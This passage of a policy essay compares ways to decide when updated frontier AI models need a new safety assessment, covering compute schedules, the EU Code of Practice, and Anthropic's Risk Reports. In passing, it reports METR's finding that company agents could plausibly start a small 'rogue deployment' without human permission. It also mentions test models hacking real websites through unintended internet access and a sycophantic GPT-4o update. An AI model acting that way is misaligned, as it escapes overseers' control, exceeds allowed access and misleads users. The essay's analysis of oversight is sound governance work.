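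None of the three companies published how it arrived at its number. Evaluating at shorter intervals catches changes earlier but requires more evaluations, and the spread from 2x to 6x suggests that nobody knew the right balance.

#### From three months to six

Anthropic's three-month limit lasted about a year. In October 2024, the company reported on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It argued that the delay had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the changelog in the current edition of the policy, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

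A three-day delay is trivial and the argument about quality is reasonable, but the change doubled how long post-training gains could build up without a full assessment, just as the industry was about to rely on post-training much more. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer because the science was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. It kept the 4x interval, but without the calculation that had explained why 4x was safe.

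By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) scheduled testing in two stages. Anthropic first did a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it was at least 4x ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the executive in charge of the policy could order it anyway. Anthropic applied this standard to Claude Opus 4.1, a point release of August 2025.

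#### Counting small releases

The choice of baseline matters here, as it does under the state laws. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The first five releases after a full assessment would then have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 times the effective compute of the assessed model. Anthropic's 4x rule would require a comprehensive assessment at the fourth release. With the same baseline, OpenAI's 2x rule would apply at the second release and Google DeepMind's 6x rule at the fifth. Each newly assessed model would become the next baseline.

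A developer that compared each release only with its predecessor could find a 1.5x increase in effective compute every time and never reach any of the three limits. Its twentieth model would have more than 2,000 times the effective compute of its first. Anthropic's 2025 wording prevents this by using the last comprehensively assessed model as the baseline.

The time limit triggers an assessment even when progress is slow. If the releases came two months apart, the fourth would arrive eight months after the last assessment. Anthropic's six-month limit would already have required a new assessment at about the third release.

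#### Why the schedules disappeared

OpenAI removed the 2x rule from its testing scope in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could release better models more often because advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". OpenAI now tests a release if it might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability. The company also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and EU law, and notes in it that this framework, unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, depends on legal compute thresholds.

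Google DeepMind published *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and the next version of its framework on February 4, 2025. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* refers to models "flagged by an alert threshold" and appears to have dropped the numerical intervals. Anthropic kept its 4x rule the longest, but it rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, has no 4x trigger, and its main schedule is a report every three to six months.

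Effective compute had always been hard to measure because it can't be read directly from hardware. In 2023 Anthropic planned to track it through a model's performance, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen before. In 2025 the company still called the measurement an open research question. It also had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it tracked those by months elapsed. The greatest advantage of raw compute is that a developer can calculate it in advance. The schedules based on effective compute gave up that advantage, and they still did not quite test for dangerous abilities.

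The weak point was post-training. Anthropic defined a rise in effective compute by reference to a pre-trained model, so a large gain from reinforcement learning two months after an assessment might not have counted toward 4x. Unless the executive in charge intervened, the company could then have waited another four months for the next scheduled assessment.

### How well compute tracks capability

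Models trained with more compute generally do better than others built with similar methods at about the same time. Every compute threshold relies on this pattern. The objection is that methods no longer stay similar for long, and GPT-5 is the best-known example.

Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the resources behind AI models, estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5, even though it was the stronger model. OpenAI did not publish the totals. Epoch attributed the drop to new ways of training models to reason, which had made post-training so productive that OpenAI could gain more from expanding it than from another enormous pre-training run. A rule that required a new evaluation only when training compute rose would not have required one for GPT-5.

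A fixed threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a better one, from a smaller base model, with 8 × 10^25. California's law would cover only the weaker model, while the EU's lower threshold would cover both. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, because a developer that keeps expanding post-training eventually needs far more computing for that too. If Epoch is right, GPT-5 shows that compute can be a poor guide to capability for a whole generation of models, a long time in this industry, but it does not show that the two have permanently stopped rising together.

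Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count. A model may produce 100 attempts at a problem, and the developer may train on only the best ten. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. The 100 attempts therefore take 200 units of compute and the training takes 60. A developer that applied the simple formula to the ten chosen attempts would report only 60 of the 260 units, less than a quarter. The Commission's rule on discarded data would presumably require the developer to count all 260. This is manageable, but it requires careful records and a regulator that knows what to ask for.

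Even careful records of training compute would not capture changes made after training. GPT-5's setting for extra computing power per question and the browser that OpenAI gave its agents both left training compute unchanged, so a rule based on it could not trigger a new evaluation for either.

Distillation causes a different difficulty, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a company pays to use another developer's model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private examples with that model and 2 × 10^24 to train a student on them. The student's total is 3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, though it may have much of the teacher's ability. One argument for the exclusion is that counting the teacher in full would bring every small student of a large model under the rules, including many harmless ones. But the student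 may lack the teacher's safeguards, and the rules for systemic risk would then apply to it only if the Commission designated it.

Better algorithms gradually make any fixed compute threshold less useful. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. Developers could then build models as capable as those that first worried lawmakers while staying well below the threshold. Meanwhile, more and more models above 10^25 would be ordinary for their time, and their developers would have to use the rebuttal procedure to escape duties meant for frontier models. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models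 that now fall below it, but it would also impose those duties on more ordinary ones.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the broadest criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds as governments currently use them are likely to fail. One example is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training Llama on 15 trillion took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

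In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. They argue that a threshold should identify models for closer scrutiny, and evaluations should then determine which safeguards those models need. Compute works as a first filter because developers can measure it early and others can in principle verify it, whereas testing every model for dangerous abilities would be prohibitively expensive. Some false alarms are acceptable at this stage. Dangerous models that fall below the threshold are a more serious problem, which the EU can at least partly address through its power to designate them.

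This is a good defense of compute as a scope rule, and it is compatible with much of Hooker's criticism, since a useful filter may still need frequent adjustment. But it does not help much with updates to a model already covered by the rule. If a developer adds 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to a model trained with 2 × 10^26, the total rises by half a percent, whether the model learned to write better poetry or to find flaws in the software that runs a power station.

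## The case for a measured change in capability

The argument for using measured capability as the trigger is that a model's name and training compute matter to safety only as clues to what the model can do. A developer would have to carry out a new full assessment whenever tests showed that a model could do notably more than the version last assessed, whether it was released as "6", as "5.1" or as an unannounced update.

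Such a trigger would also avoid new evaluations after harmless changes. If a developer makes a model faster without changing its weights, a quick test can confirm that the model is no better at hacking than before, and the evaluators can work on something else instead of spending weeks re-evaluating it.

Tests can also give warning before a model is released. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra and found significant advances in programming and hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of results that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day. A rule triggered by release would not yet have applied to Astra. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company cannot release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has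 sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A developer has to test a model to learn whether the duty applies, so the usual solution is to run frequent screening tests and do a full assessment when the screening finds something. The EU has the most detailed rules of this type.

### One model from pre-training to retirement

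EU rules mostly avoid the argument over whether an updated model is "new". In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, because developers distill models, merge their weights, and quantize them (store the weights less precisely so that the model takes less computing power to run). It therefore decided that a developer's work after the large pre-training run "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". This applies whether the work happens before or after the model goes on sale, and even if the developer pays another firm to do it.

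A developer must keep assessing and reducing a model's systemic risk for as long as the model lasts, even if its updates never create a new model. The Commission expects both ongoing measures and "more comprehensive and thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions".

Calling the new weights "6" might help make them a new model in California, but not in the EU. If The Next Web correctly reported that OpenAI did not fully redo its base training between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, GPT-5 may have been a later stage of an older model in the Commission's terms.

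Lawyers differ in how confidently they describe the rule. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that the original developer's later work is "never a new model". BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), an entry in a university's legal database, says more cautiously that fine-tuning, distillation, quantization and merging "generally" stay within the same lifecycle.

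The difference could matter for distillation. A developer might pre-train a small model from scratch, partly on text generated by its largest model. The separate pre-training run suggests that the small model is new, but BioDiritto lists distillation among the changes that usually do not create a new model. The guidelines do not clearly settle whether such a model is new, and the European Commission notes in its FAQ that each case will still need its own assessment.

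### From a light test to a full assessment

The Code of Practice, not the guidelines, details what a developer should do when it updates a model. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

#### What counts as the model

Samwald and colleagues recognize that one model may have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools or safeguards. When a developer assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A company therefore can't test only the version in its consumer app and ignore a stronger one that it sells to programmers.

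When a developer compares one model with another, however, "model" means a single version. Some of the Code's exemptions depend on such comparisons.

#### Screening at trigger points

Between full assessments, a developer must run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points". The developer chooses these points and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power used to answer questions, or "affordances" (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use a browser).

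A rise in capability cannot trigger the test that first detects it, so release dates, compute and the calendar still seem necessary as triggers for a quick screening test. A sensible framework might call for screening after every month of post-training, before each change to a public identifier, and whenever the model gets a powerful new tool. These tests need not meet the strict standards for a full assessment.

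The developer must also monitor the model after launch, for example through user feedback and reports of misuse, and take account of serious incidents. If the screening, monitoring or incidents suggest a problem, the developer must test more widely or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

#### When the old justification fails

Every signatory must complete a full assessment before it first places a model on the EU market. It then sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a Model Report with a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the signatory must complete another full assessment and update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined".

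The Code's examples of such grounds cover most of the changes that a release rule or a compute rule would miss:

| What happens | Ground for a new assessment, if the effect is material |
|---|---|
| Further reinforcement learning makes the model better at finding software flaws | Its capabilities have changed |
| An update makes the model flatter its users or hide its mistakes | Its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, have changed |
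| The developer gives the same weights a browser, or much more time to think | Its affordances have changed |
| Customers start using the model to run machinery | Its use has changed |
| A similar model causes a serious incident, or nearly does | The incident may cast doubt on the justification |
| Researchers show that the old tests understated what models can do | The earlier assessment may be wrong |

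The last two rows describe cases where the model has not changed, so Measure 7.6 is broader than a trigger based only on capability. The second row would cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

The deadline depends on the cause. A developer that learns of an incident must update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". A developer that deliberately changes its model must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before making the change available on the EU market. This rule applies to unannounced updates as well as publicized launches. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval, and has five business days after signing off the updated report to share it.

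Developers can usually release a repair much faster. If a developer restores an earlier, better-behaved version of a model, or trains it to refuse more requests for help with weapons, the change does not normally undermine the argument that the model is safe enough. The developer still has to check that the repair did not break something else, but a screening test may be enough.

#### Putting a number on "materially"

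The Code does not define "materially", just as the American state laws do not define "substantially modified". It partly makes up for this by requiring each Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The Code's first example of a ground for reassessment is that one of these conditions has been met.

Suppose a developer's tests put a model at 50 on a 100-point scale of virology skill, and the developer believes serious danger begins at around 75. It could write in its report that the justification holds only while the score stays below 60. An update that scored 62 would then exceed a limit the developer had set months earlier, when no launch date depended on it. A developer could still write conditions too vague to be useful, but the AI Office would see them in advance and could ask for better ones.

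Samwald and colleagues also require developers to leave a safety margin when judging risks acceptable. The margin must allow for possible "capability improvements after the time of assessment", weak elicitation and safeguards that people may get around. In the virology example, the margin is the 15 points between 60 and 75. Anthropic's old 6x buffer served a similar purpose for effective compute. A developer with such a margin can release a slightly better model without a full assessment, because the last assessment already allowed for slight improvements.

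The AI Office will probably discuss with a company whether a particular change was material before it considers a fine. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expected these to intensify after August 2026. The Office plans to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

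### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A new pre-training run creates a new model, even if the result is a cheaper product with no new capabilities. Fully assessing every such model would waste a lot of expert time. Appendix 2 of the Code therefore reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer already understands.

The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model". It has to meet three conditions:

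1. The model went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, with a finding that its risks were acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that the model's risks are unacceptable.

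Some models meet the first condition without having gone through the Code's process. A developer could compare a new model with one from early 2025 that was tested much less thoroughly than the Code now requires, as long as the developer had been given no reason to worry since.

The new model then has to pass its own test against the reference:

1. After going through the ways the model could cause harm, the developer does not foresee any materially different scenario.
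2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference, within "a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards or a new design, could be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

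The word "all" rules out averaging. If a model scores 10 points lower in chemistry and 6 points higher in hacking, its lower average does not let it pass on hacking. The Code also applies the comparison to one risk at a time, so the same model could be similarly safe in chemistry and still need the complete set of tests in hacking.

If a model passes for a given risk, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to the model to monitor the risk afterwards. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update the Model Report every six months. The developer does not have to publish a summary of the report for a similarly safe or safer model. The developer must still look for risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

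These exemptions make sense if the comparison is right, but the outside evaluators and researchers who are most likely to notice an error have the least access. The public may not see even a summary of the argument. That leaves the AI Office to catch the error by reading a justification from the company that wants the exemption.

If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or to complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. The developer could make several more releases in that time.

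### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose which updates to test

Companies' own policies also use capability to decide which updates they cover. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a new or updated product if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. Frontier models that OpenAI plans to release are the clearest case. The framework also covers a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer apply. It covers small updates and distilled models when their capabilities rise significantly and unexpectedly.

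The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes two stages of testing, with automated procedures supplemented by in-depth reviews. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", which ties publication to a release even though the duty to test depends on capability. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document on legal compliance that May.

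Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assesses risk before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. It also uses alert thresholds, which are test scores meant to signal that a model could reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests.

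OpenAI's rule is mainly about how near a model is to the next danger level, whereas Google DeepMind's rule for later versions is about how much the model's capability has changed. Anthropic's policy also considers change, through a test of whether a model is "significantly more capable". The two approaches can treat the same update differently. Suppose the danger level on some test is 75. An update that lifts a model from 20 to 45 is a very large improvement, so it should count as material under Google DeepMind's rule, but a developer using OpenAI's rule might reasonably decide that the model had no plausible chance of reaching 75. An update from 70 to 74 is small but should worry OpenAI's evaluators more. Google DeepMind would have to rely on its alert threshold to catch it.

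OpenAI's approach seems to use evaluators' time more sensibly, but this depends heavily on having a well-defined danger level and good tests. A jump from 20 to 45 is a sign that something about the training has changed, and a cautious developer would want to know what, if only because the next jump might be as large.

OpenAI's framework also leaves a gap after a model crosses a threshold. The company treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology. A later model may be much better at biology without plausibly reaching Critical, and if the existing safeguards report still covers the risk, the framework does not clearly require the full process again. The reasoning is that the safeguards are already in place. But OpenAI tested them on a weaker model, and a filter that was good enough when an occasional leak gave a novice modest help may not be good enough when a leak gives much more help.

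### Many small steps

A capability trigger depends on the choice of baseline, as do the state laws and the effective-compute schedules. Suppose a policy requires a full assessment after a gain of 10 points. A fully assessed model scores 50, and each of the next five releases scores 4 points higher than the one before.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
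|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed model | 50 | – | – |
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12, so the developer carries out a full assessment |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 8 |

No model gains 10 points over the previous release, so comparing consecutive releases would never trigger an assessment. If each model is compared with the last fully assessed one instead, the third release triggers an assessment, and the sixth would trigger the next. As long as each assessment is finished before release, customers never use a model that is 10 or more points better than the last fully assessed model.

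Comparing each update with the last assessed model also prevents some false alarms. If one update accidentally lowers the score from 50 to 43 and the next raises it to 54, the second update is 11 points better than its predecessor but only 4 points better than the assessed model. A company that compared each release with the one before it would run a full assessment mainly because it had fixed a mistake.

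Even a developer that chooses the right baseline can lose track of a slow change if it redoes only part of an assessment. Suppose each release gains 4 points in hacking and 1 point in biology. Hacking passes the limit at the third release, so the developer repeats its hacking tests, reuses its old biology results, and declares the third release fully assessed. If it now measures both skills from that release, it no longer counts the 3 points already gained in biology. The same happens at the sixth, ninth and twelfth releases. By the twelfth, the model has gained 12 points in biology since its last full biology assessment, but the trigger for biology has never fired. With a separate baseline for each risk, it would have fired at the tenth release.

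Fixed limits are simpler. If the Model Report's justification fails at 60, the third release crosses that limit whatever the developer compares it with. A developer cannot get around a fixed limit by splitting an update into smaller ones, although it can set the limit too high.

Measure 7.6 also handles small steps fairly well, although it doesn't mention them. The test is whether the justification in the Model Report, which the developer wrote about a particular state of the model, still holds. If the first two releases leave the report unchanged, the third has to be judged against the same justification, so the full 12 points count. This protection weakens if the developer revises its justification slightly after every release, reusing almost all of its earlier tests each time, because each revision moves the baseline.

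### Can one reference model lead to another?

The same problem could arise under Appendix 2. Suppose model A has had a full assessment, B passes as similarly safe to A, and the developer then wants to compare C with B. If the Code allows this, D can then be compared with C, and so on, and the last model in the chain could be much more capable than A without having had a full assessment.

The Code's wording suggests that B cannot be the reference model for C. To qualify, B would have to have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", unless it was already on sale when the Code came out. If B's developer used the exemptions, it skipped parts of that process. The Code calls those parts "exempted and/or reduced" and requires the developer to complete them if A loses its status. It would be strange to call the process complete while parts of it were unfinished. On this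 reading, C has to be compared with A.

But the Code does not explicitly forbid chains. A developer could argue that B completed the full process in the form Appendix 2 prescribes for it, was found to pose acceptable risk, and had its report submitted to the AI Office like any other model's. The argument is weak, but a company facing a launch deadline might make it.

A chain could more plausibly form through the reuse of old results, which the Code allows where they are "still appropriate". A developer might run an expensive trial of whether version 5 helps novices in a laboratory, then reuse the results for versions 5.1 and 5.2. The developer would claim no exemption under Appendix 2 for either version, and each could be said to have completed the full process, so each could become a reference model for the next product. The soundness of each evaluation would then depend on whether someone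 checked that the version 5 trial was still informative about the new version.

If chains were possible, the Code's other conditions would slow them down without reliably stopping them. The developer must use a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. Suppose a developer would otherwise disregard gains of up to 5 points as minor, and the margin lowers that limit to 2. A chain would then need ten models instead of four to gain 20 points, which would still take less than a year with monthly releases. The margin applies to each comparison separately, so it starts again with every new reference model.

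The condition about "other reasonable grounds" appears twice, once for the new model and once for the reference model. The developer must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model's risk is materially higher than the reference model's. A long chain of models might meet this condition, because each model is close to the one before. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A company that knows its reference model is 16 points more capable than anything it has fully assessed may well have such grounds, particularly if the limit in the original report was 10. This second condition is the better protection, but it takes effect only when the accumulated change makes the risk look unacceptable, which may be late.

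American law lets a company sell many kinds of medical device without new clinical trials if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The new device can then serve as the comparison for another, forming a chain. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013) traced the ancestry of an artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through dozens of devices and more than five decades. Its ancestors included metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned. DePuy recalled the ASR XL in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. A hip and a language model have little in common, and AI developers have the great advantage that they can keep the weights of the first model in a chain and run the same tests on it and the latest model in the same week, whereas nobody can easily repeat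 a clinical trial of a hip from the 1960s.

The EU could close the gap in Appendix 2 by adding one sentence requiring every comparison to be with a model that underwent the full set of tests for the risk in question. It could add this when the AI Office reviews the Code, which the European Commission has said will happen at least every two years.

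## The case for regular reports on everything a developer runs

A release, a compute total and a rise in test scores all belong to a particular model, so any rule based on them must specify which model it covers and what to compare that model with. The fourth candidate avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a developer to report at fixed intervals on all the models it runs, whatever it calls them. Because the reports are due on set dates, the developer gains nothing by splitting one update into ten or by giving it a minor version number such as 5.1.

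Some dangers also come from how a company behaves, and even perfect tests of every new model would miss them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The disclosure came in a report that covered both the company's models and its conduct.

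### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use models for their own programming and research before selling them, and they never sell some of them. The same August report described an unreleased "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Staff still used it heavily. A rule triggered by release would never apply to such a model, although SB 53 separately requires summaries of risk from internal use.

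A general measure of capability might have missed Model 2 as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's overall capability index, or about a month of ordinary progress. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't bother with a range of other skills. If so, a screening test based on the overall index would have been worst at detecting the ability that matters most inside an AI company.

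One worry about internal use is that AI agents could act against their own developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this risk in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have made one that was hard to shut down, though METR expected that to become more plausible within months. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and described it as "entity-based rather than model-specific", because the risk depends on a company's monitoring and security as much as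 on its models.

### Models that keep changing

Frequent updates cause a different problem for release triggers, because evaluators may not be able to keep up. A determined team could perhaps keep pace with OpenAI's changes to the model behind chat-latest. But if a developer updates a model every week and a full assessment takes 20 business days, customers will be using weights four updates newer than the ones tested by the time the evaluators finish. If the evaluators start again immediately, they will be just as far behind a month later. A model that kept learning as it worked would not have separate versions to count.

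A developer can deal with this by covering a whole family of models in a regular report. It might argue that any version is safe enough if it comes from a certain training process, stays within certain test scores and runs under certain monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic suggested that a developer could give "a single analysis covering a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. Such an argument depends on the training process staying under control. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o was an update to an existing model, so the developer would still need screening tests to notice when an update had gone wrong.

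### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic adopted regular reporting in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The company promised a Risk Report every three to six months and said it would not publish one with each new release. It still publishes system cards for individual models.

A Risk Report covers every model on public release. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges could add significant risk, including at least any it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". For each model, or each group of similar models, the company must present test results and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If it decided between reports to use a risky model internally, it must also discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable. Without this requirement, the company could start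 using a model just after one report, retire it before the next, and never have to discuss it.

Two further rules apply between reports, and Anthropic has already rewritten both. It said version 3.3, dated May 26, 2026, refined its approach to these "off-cycle updates". Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2, and the changes it lists for that version don't mention off-cycle updates, so the current wording appears to date from May.

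| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Date the Risk Report describes | The day of publication | A "coverage date" up to 30 days earlier |
| A public release needs its own analysis if it is | Significantly more capable than any model in the latest Risk Report | Significantly more capable than all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analyzed in any public document |
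| An internal model needs its own analysis | Within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that it belongs in a Risk Report | Within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that its risks significantly exceed those of all publicly analyzed models |

The second row changes the baseline. Suppose a gain of 10 points counts as significant (Anthropic gives no number), the best model in the latest Risk Report scores 50, and the next three releases score 54, 58 and 62. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must discuss how the third release affects the Risk Report, because it scores 12 points above the best model in that report. Under version 3.4, if the system cards for the first two releases analyzed the relevant risks, the rule doesn't apply to the third, because it scores only 4 points above the second.

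There is a reasonable case for the newer wording, because requiring a company to explain a model's risks again would be busywork if a system card had already explained them properly. But the policy doesn't specify how thorough a public analysis has to be before it can move the baseline, so a few thin pages might be enough. The next Risk Report has to cover all the public models within six months anyway, which limits the damage. A chain of comparisons under the EU Code could run for longer than that.

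The 30-day limit for internal models starts only when Anthropic decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. A model could be in heavy use for two months before the 30 days begin.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked mainly through capability thresholds. When it replaced that policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

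That experience is a decent argument for reporting on a schedule. Evidence that takes many months to collect will rarely be ready when the model it concerns launches, but the company can use it in its next report on all its models.

Anthropic also had a reason largely unrelated to timing. It argued that if a company paused alone to add safeguards, less careful developers could set the pace. It therefore turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and stopped implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. A company could adopt regular reports without weakening its other promises in this way, so the two changes deserve separate judgments.

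In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund were most concerned about the pause. They expect that a report that admits unacceptable risk but still justifies a release would cause much less alarm than a halt to development. They also complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Their view became more positive as they studied the policy, largely because the reports cover internal models and explain the company's decisions, which they found no other frontier developer doing in a structured way.

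Mowshowitz moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had accused the company of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. After the August report, Mowshowitz admitted having been wrong to doubt the value of Risk Reports, since Anthropic had revealed a lot of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Some objections remained, including that the report is 186 pages long, that its main threat models leave out cyberattacks, and that it relies on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehave. The company had overlooked 141,006 cases in which a model under test had unintended access to the internet. In three incidents, models hacked real websites.

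A schedule can ensure that a report appears, but not that its reasoning is sound. The first Risk Report, in February, argued that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### What happens between two reports

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, with a coverage date of July 15. If Anthropic takes the full six months, the third will appear on February 14, 2027. A model that went into use on July 16 could therefore wait almost seven months for its first Risk Report. By Mowshowitz's figure of about 1.5 index points a month, the best models would gain about ten points in that time.

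The off-cycle rules exist to prevent such a wait when a model is much more capable. Claude Mythos Preview, a large jump from Claude Opus 4.6, came between the February and August reports, and Anthropic published a separate risk report on it. A sensible system would require that report, but the regular schedule did not prompt it. The off-cycle rule for public models depends on both a release and a judgment about capability, so it brings back two of the triggers that regular reports were supposed to replace, along with the problem of deciding what "significantly" means.

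In November 2026, a different kind of change came between reports. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company can reach it if it sees or expects two years' normal progress in one, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. For example, if developers normally used 3 times as much compute each year and used it 3 times as efficiently, effective compute would grow 9-fold in a normal year and about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace.

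The August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, though most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed it.

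On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. One day earlier, it had tentatively concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

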